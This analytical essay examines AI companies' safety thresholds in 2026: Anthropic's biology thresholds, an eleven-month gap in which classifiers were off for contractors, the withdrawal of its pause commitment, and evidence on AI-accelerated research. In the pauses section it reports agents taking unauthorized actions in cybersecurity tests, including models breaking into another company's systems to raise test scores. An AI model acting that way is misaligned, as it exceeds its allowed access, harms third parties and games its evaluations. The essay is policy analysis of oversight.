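Anthropic has become steadily more confident that its models meet the lower threshold, which it now calls CB-1. In May 2025 it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed it. In February 2026 it wrote that its ASL-3 models "potentially do meet" the threshold. hugobowne's notes in *CB Threat Models* summarize its view of Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model from April 2026, as "likely crossed." Claude Mythos 5 then met the threshold, according to gentic.news. Anthropic therefore put safeguards in place as a precaution about eleven months before it thought a model had probably crossed. If it had waited until then, it would have released several increasingly capable models with weaker protection.

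The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could be worse than anything in nature. Anthropic changed its wording in May 2026.

| | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "Significantly help" threat actors | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier |
| Who uses it | For example, moderately resourced teams backed by experts | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
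| Compared with | Not specified | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The new version is easier to apply because it fixes a baseline, describes the team, and explains that "scarce" means perhaps hundreds of specialists worldwide. It also lowers the harm required. But a model must be much more capable to meet it, since replacing a leading specialist is harder than significantly helping a team that lacks one.

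That difference mattered within three months. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that its models may significantly help the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026)). Under the old wording, Anthropic would have found it much harder to conclude that they fell short. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls it reasonable to focus on models substituting for experts, but worries that the threshold now ignores other routes to a new weapon. He expects AI companies to rewrite any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses, and wants them to honor thresholds even when they think a case should not count.

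Anthropic could have improved the wording and still reported whether its models met both the old and new versions, so that readers could see how much of the conclusion depended on the change. According to gentic.news, Anthropic introduced safeguards for both thresholds with Mythos 5, so the change had less practical effect than the wording suggests. Mowshowitz also expects companies to act on an obvious danger even if a model technically falls below the threshold. That is reassuring about the decision, but it means that outsiders must rely on the company's judgment instead of the threshold.

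These broader safeguards also hinder legitimate users more. In a post about its biology safeguards, Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model for general release, passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model. The company acknowledges that this makes Fable unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development, and says it wants to give vetted researchers more access. A rule of acting whenever danger cannot be ruled out becomes harder to sustain as false alarms disrupt more legitimate work.

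### Eleven months without classifiers

The August report also revealed that, from their introduction in May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's original classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that a setting meant for internal use had turned off both the classifiers and the record of what they would have flagged, so there was no log to alert anyone.

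Six months earlier, Anthropic had published a list of who could use its models without the classifiers. The list included one life-sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions, government users with security clearances, and a few hundred other people, but not the contractors. Anthropic had relied on this incomplete information when it concluded that its safeguards met its own standard and that the risk was "very low." It has now changed that February rating to "low."

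Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people tried to elicit dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic also argues that building a weapon would take weeks of sustained help, while most of these conversations were short.

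Serious misuse therefore seems unlikely, though an automated search can miss things. But Anthropic admits that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, many of which had weak screening. The main protection was that potential attackers did not know about the gap. Anthropic's more worrying conclusion is that other such gaps are now more likely to exist. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) similarly argues, about the logging, that a safety control that also disables its own alarm is a serious failure even if nobody exploits it.

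Most debate about these thresholds concerns whether a model has crossed them. In this case, Anthropic decided to act and announced that it had, but did not fully do so for almost a year. Organizations need to test the response to a tripwire as well as its indicator, for example by regularly sending forbidden requests through every route by which people can reach the model. The February report described such a test for Anthropic's commercial platforms, but the contractors used a different route.

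### Safety margins

One proposed remedy for ambiguity is to act well before the threshold. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for tests that would give warning while a model still had a sixfold margin in "effective compute" before becoming dangerous. Effective compute combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in algorithms.

A sixfold margin could leave enough time for a serious study. Anthropic's current policy gives a ninefold increase in effective compute per year as an example of normal progress. At that rate, the margin would last about ten months, slightly longer than the wet-lab trial took from its first session to publication.

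Anthropic had promised a margin of six times the effective compute, measured from a capability threshold that it could not locate. It dropped the margin in October 2024 because nobody could say how much better at biology a model would become with that much more compute. Anthropic also admits on its policy page that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the margin.

Google's alert thresholds avoid part of this problem because they rely on test results instead of forecasts about compute. Somebody still has to judge how far a score is from real danger. Adding a margin also doesn't end disputes, because people will argue about whether a model has reached the alert threshold, which is set at a lower level of capability.

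That is an improvement if responding to a mistaken alert does little harm. It is less attractive for safeguards that keep biologists from doing their work. A margin measured in months may be more practical than one measured in compute. If a proper trial takes eight months, a company could apply the safeguards when the trial starts and keep them until the results show that a model of current strength is safe.

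### Limit evaluations

Another remedy is to make the test resemble the danger as closely as safety allows. Holden Karnofsky, who proposed if-then commitments, calls such tests "limit" evaluations. If people fail at a realistic task even with the model's help, the company has good evidence that the model is below the threshold, and if they succeed, it is much harder to argue that the test was too easy.

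In one of Anthropic's tests for the higher threshold, experts with PhDs used Claude Opus 4.6 to work out a detailed protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. The company had decided that an average of at least 1.8 critical failures per protocol would count as evidence that the model was not yet dangerous at this level. The average was 5.6, about three times the criterion. This result was far clearer than any from the quick tests, although it concerned a written protocol and not laboratory work.

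The wet-lab trial was closer still to the real danger, but its result was less clear. Few people finish realistic tasks because they are difficult, so a trial needs many participants to detect a difference, and it is slow to run. Studying individual steps gives more data, but then somebody has to decide whether getting further through a procedure matters if nobody completes it. Mowshowitz argues that a figure like 1.42 is not very worrying in itself. He is more concerned about AI that speeds up the work tenfold or enables people to do things they could not otherwise do.

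Companies could make these trials more useful by agreeing beforehand on what a result would mean. Anthropic had a threshold of 2.8 for its planning trial, but no company had announced what ratio in the wet-lab trial would lead it to add or remove safeguards, so optimists and pessimists could both claim that its result supported them. Larger trials that run continuously, with new models replacing old ones, would also reduce the delay. They would be expensive, but several companies need the same answer and could share the cost.

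### Precursor thresholds

A company can also set thresholds for easier abilities that a model is likely to acquire before the dangerous one. Answering virology questions and completing computer-based biology tasks are natural choices, because models seem to help novices with these before they help much with laboratory work. Tests of these abilities are quick and cheap enough to run on every new model.

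The risk is that a company sets a precursor threshold, then decides it was unimportant once a model passes it. Anthropic's original policy treated the ability to replicate and survive autonomously as a reason for stronger safeguards. In 2024 the company made this ability a "checkpoint" that leads only to more testing and faster preparation, explaining that the ability did not warrant ASL-3 at the level it had first considered. That may have been correct, but a precursor threshold that requires no response does not commit the company to anything.

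Gentic.news favors intermediate warning levels because, without them, uncertain evidence tends to be read as showing that a model has not crossed the threshold. These levels work only if each has its own modest response. If a model passes a virology test, for example, the company might have to begin a laboratory trial and finish building its classifiers. If the model substantially helps novices with computer-based tasks, the company might have to switch those classifiers on. Neither step would require proof that the model could help someone build a weapon, and the slow laboratory trial would be under way before the company needed its results.

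## Anthropic's withdrawal of its commitment to pause

Turning on classifiers is a fairly easy response to an ambiguous test. In 2023 Anthropic also promised to take a very difficult step and stop training or releasing stronger models if it could not make them adequately safe. It withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026, before it had had to act on it. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI each paused parts of their work twice anyway, at times they chose themselves.

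### The promise and its escape clause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote in bold type that "we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Under the policy, if a model in training set off a warning test and the next level of protections was not ready, staff would pause the training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the model was close to the dangerous level, training would not resume until the protections existed. If it had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down access and consider deleting the model. The company also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

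In a footnote on measuring a model's danger, Anthropic excluded other companies' models from the comparison, reasoning that a catastrophic risk from their models would not make one from its own acceptable. The 2023 policy made an exception only for an "extreme emergency." *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces how the company widened that exception in the policy's second version.

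| | First version, 2023 | Second version, from October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | A "clearly bad actor," such as a rogue state | Any other developer at the frontier |
| What they are doing | Scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent | Passing a capability threshold, or about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posing a serious risk |
| Why Anthropic may loosen its rules | AI would help in the defense | Anthropic would add little to the existing risk |
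| What Anthropic must do in return | Consult governments and make its case publicly where possible | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate |

The later clause relies on the comparison with rivals that Anthropic had rejected in 2023. It was also easy to miss, because it is in the seventeenth footnote of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The summary at the front, like the one in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), still describes a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

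Anthropic loosened other terms before 2026. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models that needed the level below. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. It argued that few employees could do this and that misuse by large numbers of users was the greater danger. That may be right, but Anthropic changed the requirement eight days before announcing that it had put ASL-3 protections in place.

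### How binding people thought it was

A careful reader could have seen that the policy was not a firm constraint, because Anthropic's board could amend it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on such changes. Several employees nevertheless described it as much firmer. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the bold sentence.

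Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied them to the mast, like Ulysses. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Since the change, Hubinger has said he meant only that the policy showed where the lines were, not that they would never move. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, had called the policy empty from the start.

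Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the policy's rewrite, had always regarded the original as a first version. But he concedes that it was easy to read as a promise to pause, and he holds Anthropic responsible for that impression.

The impression was useful to the company. Habryka argues that it made working there socially acceptable for safety-minded people. According to Mowshowitz, many people who feared AI saw the policy as a compromise in which Anthropic could keep building more powerful models but would stop if it failed to meet its own conditions. Kydland and Prescott's argument about time inconsistency applies here. A promise to pause brings the company some benefits early, because people who believe it act on it. Once they have taken the jobs or dropped their objections, the company has less reason to keep the promise.

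### What version 3.0 changed

The main changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are easier to see side by side.

| Removed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|
| The commitment not to train or deploy models without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic must maintain or improve | Risk Reports every three to six months, which also cover some models used only inside the company |
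| ASL-4 as a required standard (security against theft by states is now a recommendation for the whole industry) | An officer responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside review of procedure | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but nonbinding goals |
| The footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards because of rivals | The board's power to amend the policy | Approval by the board and the trust when a decision to proceed relies heavily on the risk from rivals |

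The roadmap's value depends on how demanding its goals are. By 2 April 2026, Anthropic had completed two of them by launching ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report on data retention. Both are useful, but the first goal only required Anthropic to start the projects, which is much easier than finishing them.

Anthropic also kept a limited form of the pause. In an appendix, it promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI research. If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make its own model safe or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety and Anthropic cannot match them. The appendix was still in version 3.4 of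 the policy, which took effect in July 2026.

These promises reverse the burden of proof. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to restrain itself if it was unsure whether a model was dangerous. Now it may continue if unsure what its competitors are doing, which it expects to happen often. Karnofsky himself thinks the appendix will do little good or harm, and sees it mainly as a signal of the company's intentions.

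### Karnofsky's argument for withdrawing it

Karnofsky first argues that Anthropic had no plausible way to meet its next set of requirements within two years without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting its business so severely that the effect would be similar. Those requirements would apply once its models could help state weapons programs or dramatically accelerate AI research. People at the company generally understood that crossing either threshold would mean protecting the models from state-backed hackers, and its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing them within two years.

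Karnofsky expects the evidence at the higher thresholds to stay ambiguous for a long time, as it had for biological weapons. He thinks a company that paused during that time would seem alarmist and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire. Anthropic added in its announcement that the political climate had turned against regulation, so governments were unlikely to make other companies pause too.

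Under the cost-loss rule, the case for a pause depends heavily on what rivals do. Suppose a pause costs 10 and a dangerous model would cause a loss of 200. If pausing prevents the whole loss, it is worthwhile when the chance of danger exceeds 5 percent. If rivals would soon release similar models, so that pausing prevents only a tenth of the loss, the chance must exceed 50 percent.

Karnofsky also felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capability, or that the safeguards were on track. Declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have severely damaged Anthropic, and he believed it would have brought little public benefit. He does not think this pressure led the company to make any unreasonable decisions, but he did not want its risk assessments to depend on resisting that pressure.

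In the example above, suppose the policy requires a pause unless the chance of danger is below 5 percent. An employee who puts the chance at 20 percent but thinks a pause would be a mistake must either recommend one anyway or find reasons to report 4 percent. When a policy fixes both the threshold and the response, the estimate is the easiest part to distort.

Karnofsky also thinks the old policy did some good. It pushed many departments to cooperate on making models hard to misuse, which proved difficult but achievable. The security goals worked less well because staff disagreed about what they required, and he worries that the focus on preventing model theft distracted from more ordinary security work. He wants goals that a company can reach with effort, which is the idea behind the roadmap.

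### The broken-promise objection

The critics complain that people relied on Anthropic's promise to pause, and that a company should face consequences for breaking a promise even when breaking it is wise. Few of them wanted Anthropic to pause simply because it had said it would. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and says abandoning it was right, although he thinks Anthropic should stop scaling for other reasons. Mowshowitz thanks the company for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. But he argues that if Anthropic can rewrite a commitment when it becomes burdensome, the commitment is only a statement of intent.

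The critics also see a pattern of Anthropic replacing one assurance with another. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. After Anthropic did push it, the scaling policy became the new reason to trust the company. On this view, the roadmap and the promises about competitors deserve less trust than the policy they replaced.

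Karnofsky replies that Anthropic cannot change the policy whenever it likes, since he spent about a year pushing for the revision. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, because a strong presumption against loosening a policy would make companies afraid to admit mistakes. A year of internal debate does make hasty changes harder, but it gave outsiders no warning, and the policy requires none, since Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. A few months' notice would have been a small burden on the company and would have given people who relied on the promise time to respond.

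### GovAI's three options

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and became more positive as they studied it. They describe three choices that Anthropic had:

1. Keep the commitment and actually pause if adequate safeguards were out of reach. Anthropic would fall behind and, in its own view, lose its ability to do useful safety research.
2. Keep the commitment and use the escape clause when the time came. This would reward the company for arguing that it added little to the risk, even if it added a lot.
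3. Drop the commitment, explain why, and offer other measures in its place.

They prefer the third because an honest policy is better than a promise nobody will keep. They also value the Risk Reports, since no other leading developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. They note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and suggest firmer promises it could have made alone, such as minimum spending on safety or board approval before releasing very capable models.

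Anthropic could also have limited its commitment to pause instead of withdrawing it. It could have promised to stop for a fixed period, such as two months, when it could not rule out that a model had crossed a higher threshold, and used the time to gather evidence and brief governments. It could also have required stronger evidence for a pause than for less burdensome safeguards, as the cost-loss rule recommends. Either change would have reduced the pressure on its risk assessments. Karnofsky would object that nobody can specify in advance when even a short pause is wise, but a mistaken pause of two months does far less damage than one of several years.

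### What the record supports

Anthropic is right that it always reserved the power to change the policy, and it did not reduce the safeguards already required for its current models. But the record does not support the claim that outsiders simply misread the policy, because Anthropic used the word "commitment" prominently for more than two years and its own employees defended the strong reading.

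Anthropic did not use its escape clause either, which applied when a rival was about to cross a threshold without proper safeguards and posed a serious risk. In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic describes a world where careful developers pause while careless ones race ahead, and says that this "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. It therefore removed the commitment before that situation had occurred, using its general power to amend the policy, and an escape clause offers little protection when amending the policy is easier than meeting the clause's conditions.

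The evidence for distorted risk assessment is mostly Karnofsky's account, which is credible because it is awkward for his employer, though it also supports a change he wanted. Even without the pause, Anthropic still had reasons to find that a model falls short of a threshold, since stronger safeguards cost money and annoy customers. Anthropic rewrote its higher biological threshold in May 2026, three months after dropping the pause.

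His prediction that a pause would persuade nobody is harder to assess because Anthropic had never tried one, though events that summer partly tested it.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had taken unauthorized actions during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while trying to raise their test scores. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding success.

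Anthropic disclosed its own pause on 1 September, after most of the affected training had resumed (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). OpenAI described another pause in a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, and Anthropic announced a further delay on 30 November.

| Company and date | What stopped | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face breach | Two weeks |
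| Anthropic, summer | Riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models, and some cybersecurity tests | Unauthorized actions by its agents | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | Eleven days |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training | A decision to require better security and alignment | At least six weeks |

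These pauses show an advantage of discretion. Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons would not have required it to stop because an agent had misbehaved in a cybersecurity test. Both companies responded to a danger they faced without having to argue about whether it fit a definition written years earlier.

The summer pauses also complicate Karnofsky's prediction. Both companies announced that they had slowed down, and neither seems to have been dismissed as alarmist for it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. But the pauses were much shorter than the one Karnofsky feared, and they followed obvious incidents, while his argument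 was about pausing when the evidence is ambiguous.

The letter bears on a related disagreement about whether the companies see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer that everyone slow down but does better by racing whatever the others do. A promise to slow down if others do can then help, provided that each company can check that the others have slowed down. Karnofsky doubts that the AI industry fits this model, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. The endorsements suggest that at least OpenAI and Anthropic would welcome a joint slowdown, though endorsing a letter is much easier than stopping.

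### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's November delay is a better test of discretion because no incident caused it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the key paragraph from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. He called the six-week delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

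The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay to one stage of one model would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime, so much of the progress toward later models can go on. The two-to-three-day estimate matters more than the six weeks for judging whether the world has gained time to prepare. The delay could still be worthwhile if it makes the next model safer or harder to steal.

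The forecasting group responds more broadly in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). It welcomes the delay as a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. That promise includes no indicator or threshold that would let anyone else tell when it applied.

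In April, Mowshowitz had set a small tripwire of his own by promising to admit publicly that he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. Within eight months, Anthropic produced a borderline case. Six weeks could count as an extended period by Amodei's measure but fall well short by the forecasters'.

### What discretion could not provide

A discretionary pause gives outsiders very little to rely on. Nobody outside the companies knew beforehand what would cause a pause, how long it would last, or what would have to improve before work resumed. OpenAI restarted after its August pause and stopped again in September because of another containment failure. Without published conditions for restarting, outsiders could not judge whether it had restarted too soon. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable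 and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

Rivals need the same information to slow down together. In June 2026 Anthropic said that a lasting pause would require the leading companies to take part and credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. A company that decides privately whether to pause cannot give its competitors that assurance, even if it decides well every time.

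The withdrawal also drew criticism months later. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about. The organizers gave several reasons, including Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. The signers, who numbered more than 1,000 within a week, included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and people who want AI development to go faster. Anthropic announced its training delay twelve days after the statement, but Amodei describes the delay as the company's own initiative, and the timing alone does not show that the statement prompted it.

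The companies have since adopted some narrower rules. OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying model behavior and automatically pause the model's work if staff cannot resolve the alert in that time. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. These commitments are much smaller than the one Anthropic gave up, but employees can tell exactly when they apply, and the company loses little by keeping them even when an alarm turns out to be false.

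## Thresholds for AI-accelerated research at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI also have thresholds for AI that speeds up the development of better AI. A large enough speed-up would leave less time to prepare for every other threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. On 10 November it told prospective investors that it had met its threshold, which requires a doubling in the pace of progress. It based that decision on its overall pace and on what it expected from future models. The public has seen little of the evidence.

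### From an entry-level researcher to a doubled pace

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. A model would reach it if it could "fully automate" the work of an entry-level researcher, or if it caused a "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of effective compute. In March 2025 the company split these criteria into two levels. It defined dramatic acceleration as two years of progress in one, measured against the average for 2018 to 2024. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so two years of progress would be a roughly thousandfold increase (35 × 35).

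The wording changed three times in 2026, in February, April and July. Under version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since 8 July, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if the pace of progress doubles, on these conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities."
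- The pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Because progress compounds, doubling its rate means squaring the yearly growth factor. In the policy's example, a company that normally increases its effective compute ninefold each year would need an 81-fold increase. At the old baseline of 35-fold a year, an 81-fold increase was only about fifteen months of progress, so the choice of baseline can matter as much as the requirement that the rate double.

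In its July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI made research much faster but other sources of progress slowed down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The threshold is meant to detect "dramatic recursive self-improvement," where each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. That purpose is reasonable, but the decision means that AI could do most of the company's research without meeting the threshold. The change took effect a week before the cutoff date for the next Risk Report's assessment of Anthropic's models.

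### What Anthropic must do

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to slow down. In February, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, and the much stronger security that the 2025 policy would have required at this point became only an industry-wide recommendation. The six-week training delay announced on 30 November was therefore a separate choice.

Anthropic's own plans are less demanding. It will fund ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those logs for suspicious behavior by employees or other AI systems. It will test its models' alignment and try to become better than the outsiders it pays at finding ways around its safeguards. The policy sets no deadlines for these plans. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, seven months before it declared the threshold met, so they can't count as a response to it.

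If a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would need, Anthropic must have an outside expert review a nearly complete version. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewer, who can't have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic asks for published comments within 30 days.

However, the policy defines a highly capable model as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. In November Anthropic decided that the company had met the threshold through its pace of progress, but that its newest model had not. Because the review requirement applies to models, and a company can cross the threshold between models, it is unclear whether that decision makes any existing model "highly capable" and so triggers the review.

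### The staff survey

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded, based partly on a survey of its own staff, that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

METR objected that the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options, and badly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, which matters in a small survey. Even if 16 researchers answered and all said that a model cannot replace a junior colleague, up to 17 percent of all researchers could still disagree, at the 95 percent confidence level.

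People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. The models have improved a lot since then, but the trial is still a good reason not to rely on people's impressions.

The most important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR asked for leading indicators, which would show a change earlier. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company also relied on unpublished internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

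METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only the report. It agreed because it had better evidence from its own tests of Opus 4.6 and from the months since the model's release. Anthropic's conclusion was right, but the same survey could have given equally reassuring results for a more dangerous model.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering its models as of 15 July. According to rud.is, the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low," but with less conviction, because its best tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to distinguish strong models from stronger ones.

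The report also revealed an unreleased system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to keep it internal but was not slowing development broadly. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent to Mythos 5's 50.3. Because the two measures gave different impressions of Model 2, a company could choose the one that supported the conclusion it preferred.

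In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

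METR later calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Describing that as "less than 2" is accurate but suggests a gap that nobody could have measured. METR thought "roughly 2" would have been more informative. A reader of the public version would think Anthropic was below its threshold, while a reader of the private one would see a boundary case.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. It also finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which METR calls an early warning. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

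### What METR found inside the company

On the same day, METR published a broader study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data and interviewed around fifteen employees. They did not ask to test the unreleased models. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)).

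METR's main benchmark evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The analysts plotted the scores of released and unreleased models against the date each became available to most employees. They compared the slope since October 2025 with the slope from March 2024 to October 2025. The table lists the result with some other measures of the speed-up.

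| Measure | Factor | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Informal staff polls, October 2026 | 12 | How much faster people felt at their own work |
| Code merged per day, spring 2026 | 8 | Output compared with 2021–2024 |
| Capability index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Growth since October 2025 compared with earlier growth |
| Capability index, all developers' models | 1.4 | The same comparison for a wider set of models |

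These figures can all be right. Suppose coding took 60 of every 100 hours of a researcher's work, and AI makes it eight times faster. Coding now takes 7.5 hours and everything else still takes 40, so the researcher is about 2.1 times as fast overall. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, also infers from the code figure that researchers' output has more than doubled, though some colleagues dispute this. The company's progress can still speed up by less, because experiments have to wait for computers and many ideas fail. Anthropic's policy excludes productivity as a measure for this reason.

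The estimate of 1.9 is also less certain than its interval suggests, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later change. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work.

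Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher's plausible explanation was that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, but with AI they now try far more ideas.

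### Was the line crossed?

Suppose METR's benchmark factor of 1.9 is right and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase. The other 20 percent would have happened anyway, so without AI the pace would have been 1.18 times the historical one. Progress with AI is then about 1.6 times what Anthropic could have expected without it (1.9 / 1.18), well short of double. For the ratio to reach 2, the overall pace would have to be about 2.7 times the historical one. If Anthropic instead compares its pace with the historical rate alone, a factor of 1.9 is almost enough. The policy mentions both comparisons, but people can easily confuse them.

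The answer also depends on the burden of proof. If METR's interval is treated as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the simpler comparison gives a roughly 40 percent chance that the true factor is above 2. A company that wanted to be 95 percent sure the factor was above 2 would wait for an estimate of about 2.6, while one that acted unless it was 95 percent sure the factor was below 2 would act at about 1.5.

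Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in a system card about six weeks earlier. If that figure measures the same thing, a precautionary rule would have triggered a response by late September. Anthropic had such a rule until version 3.0 removed it in February 2026.

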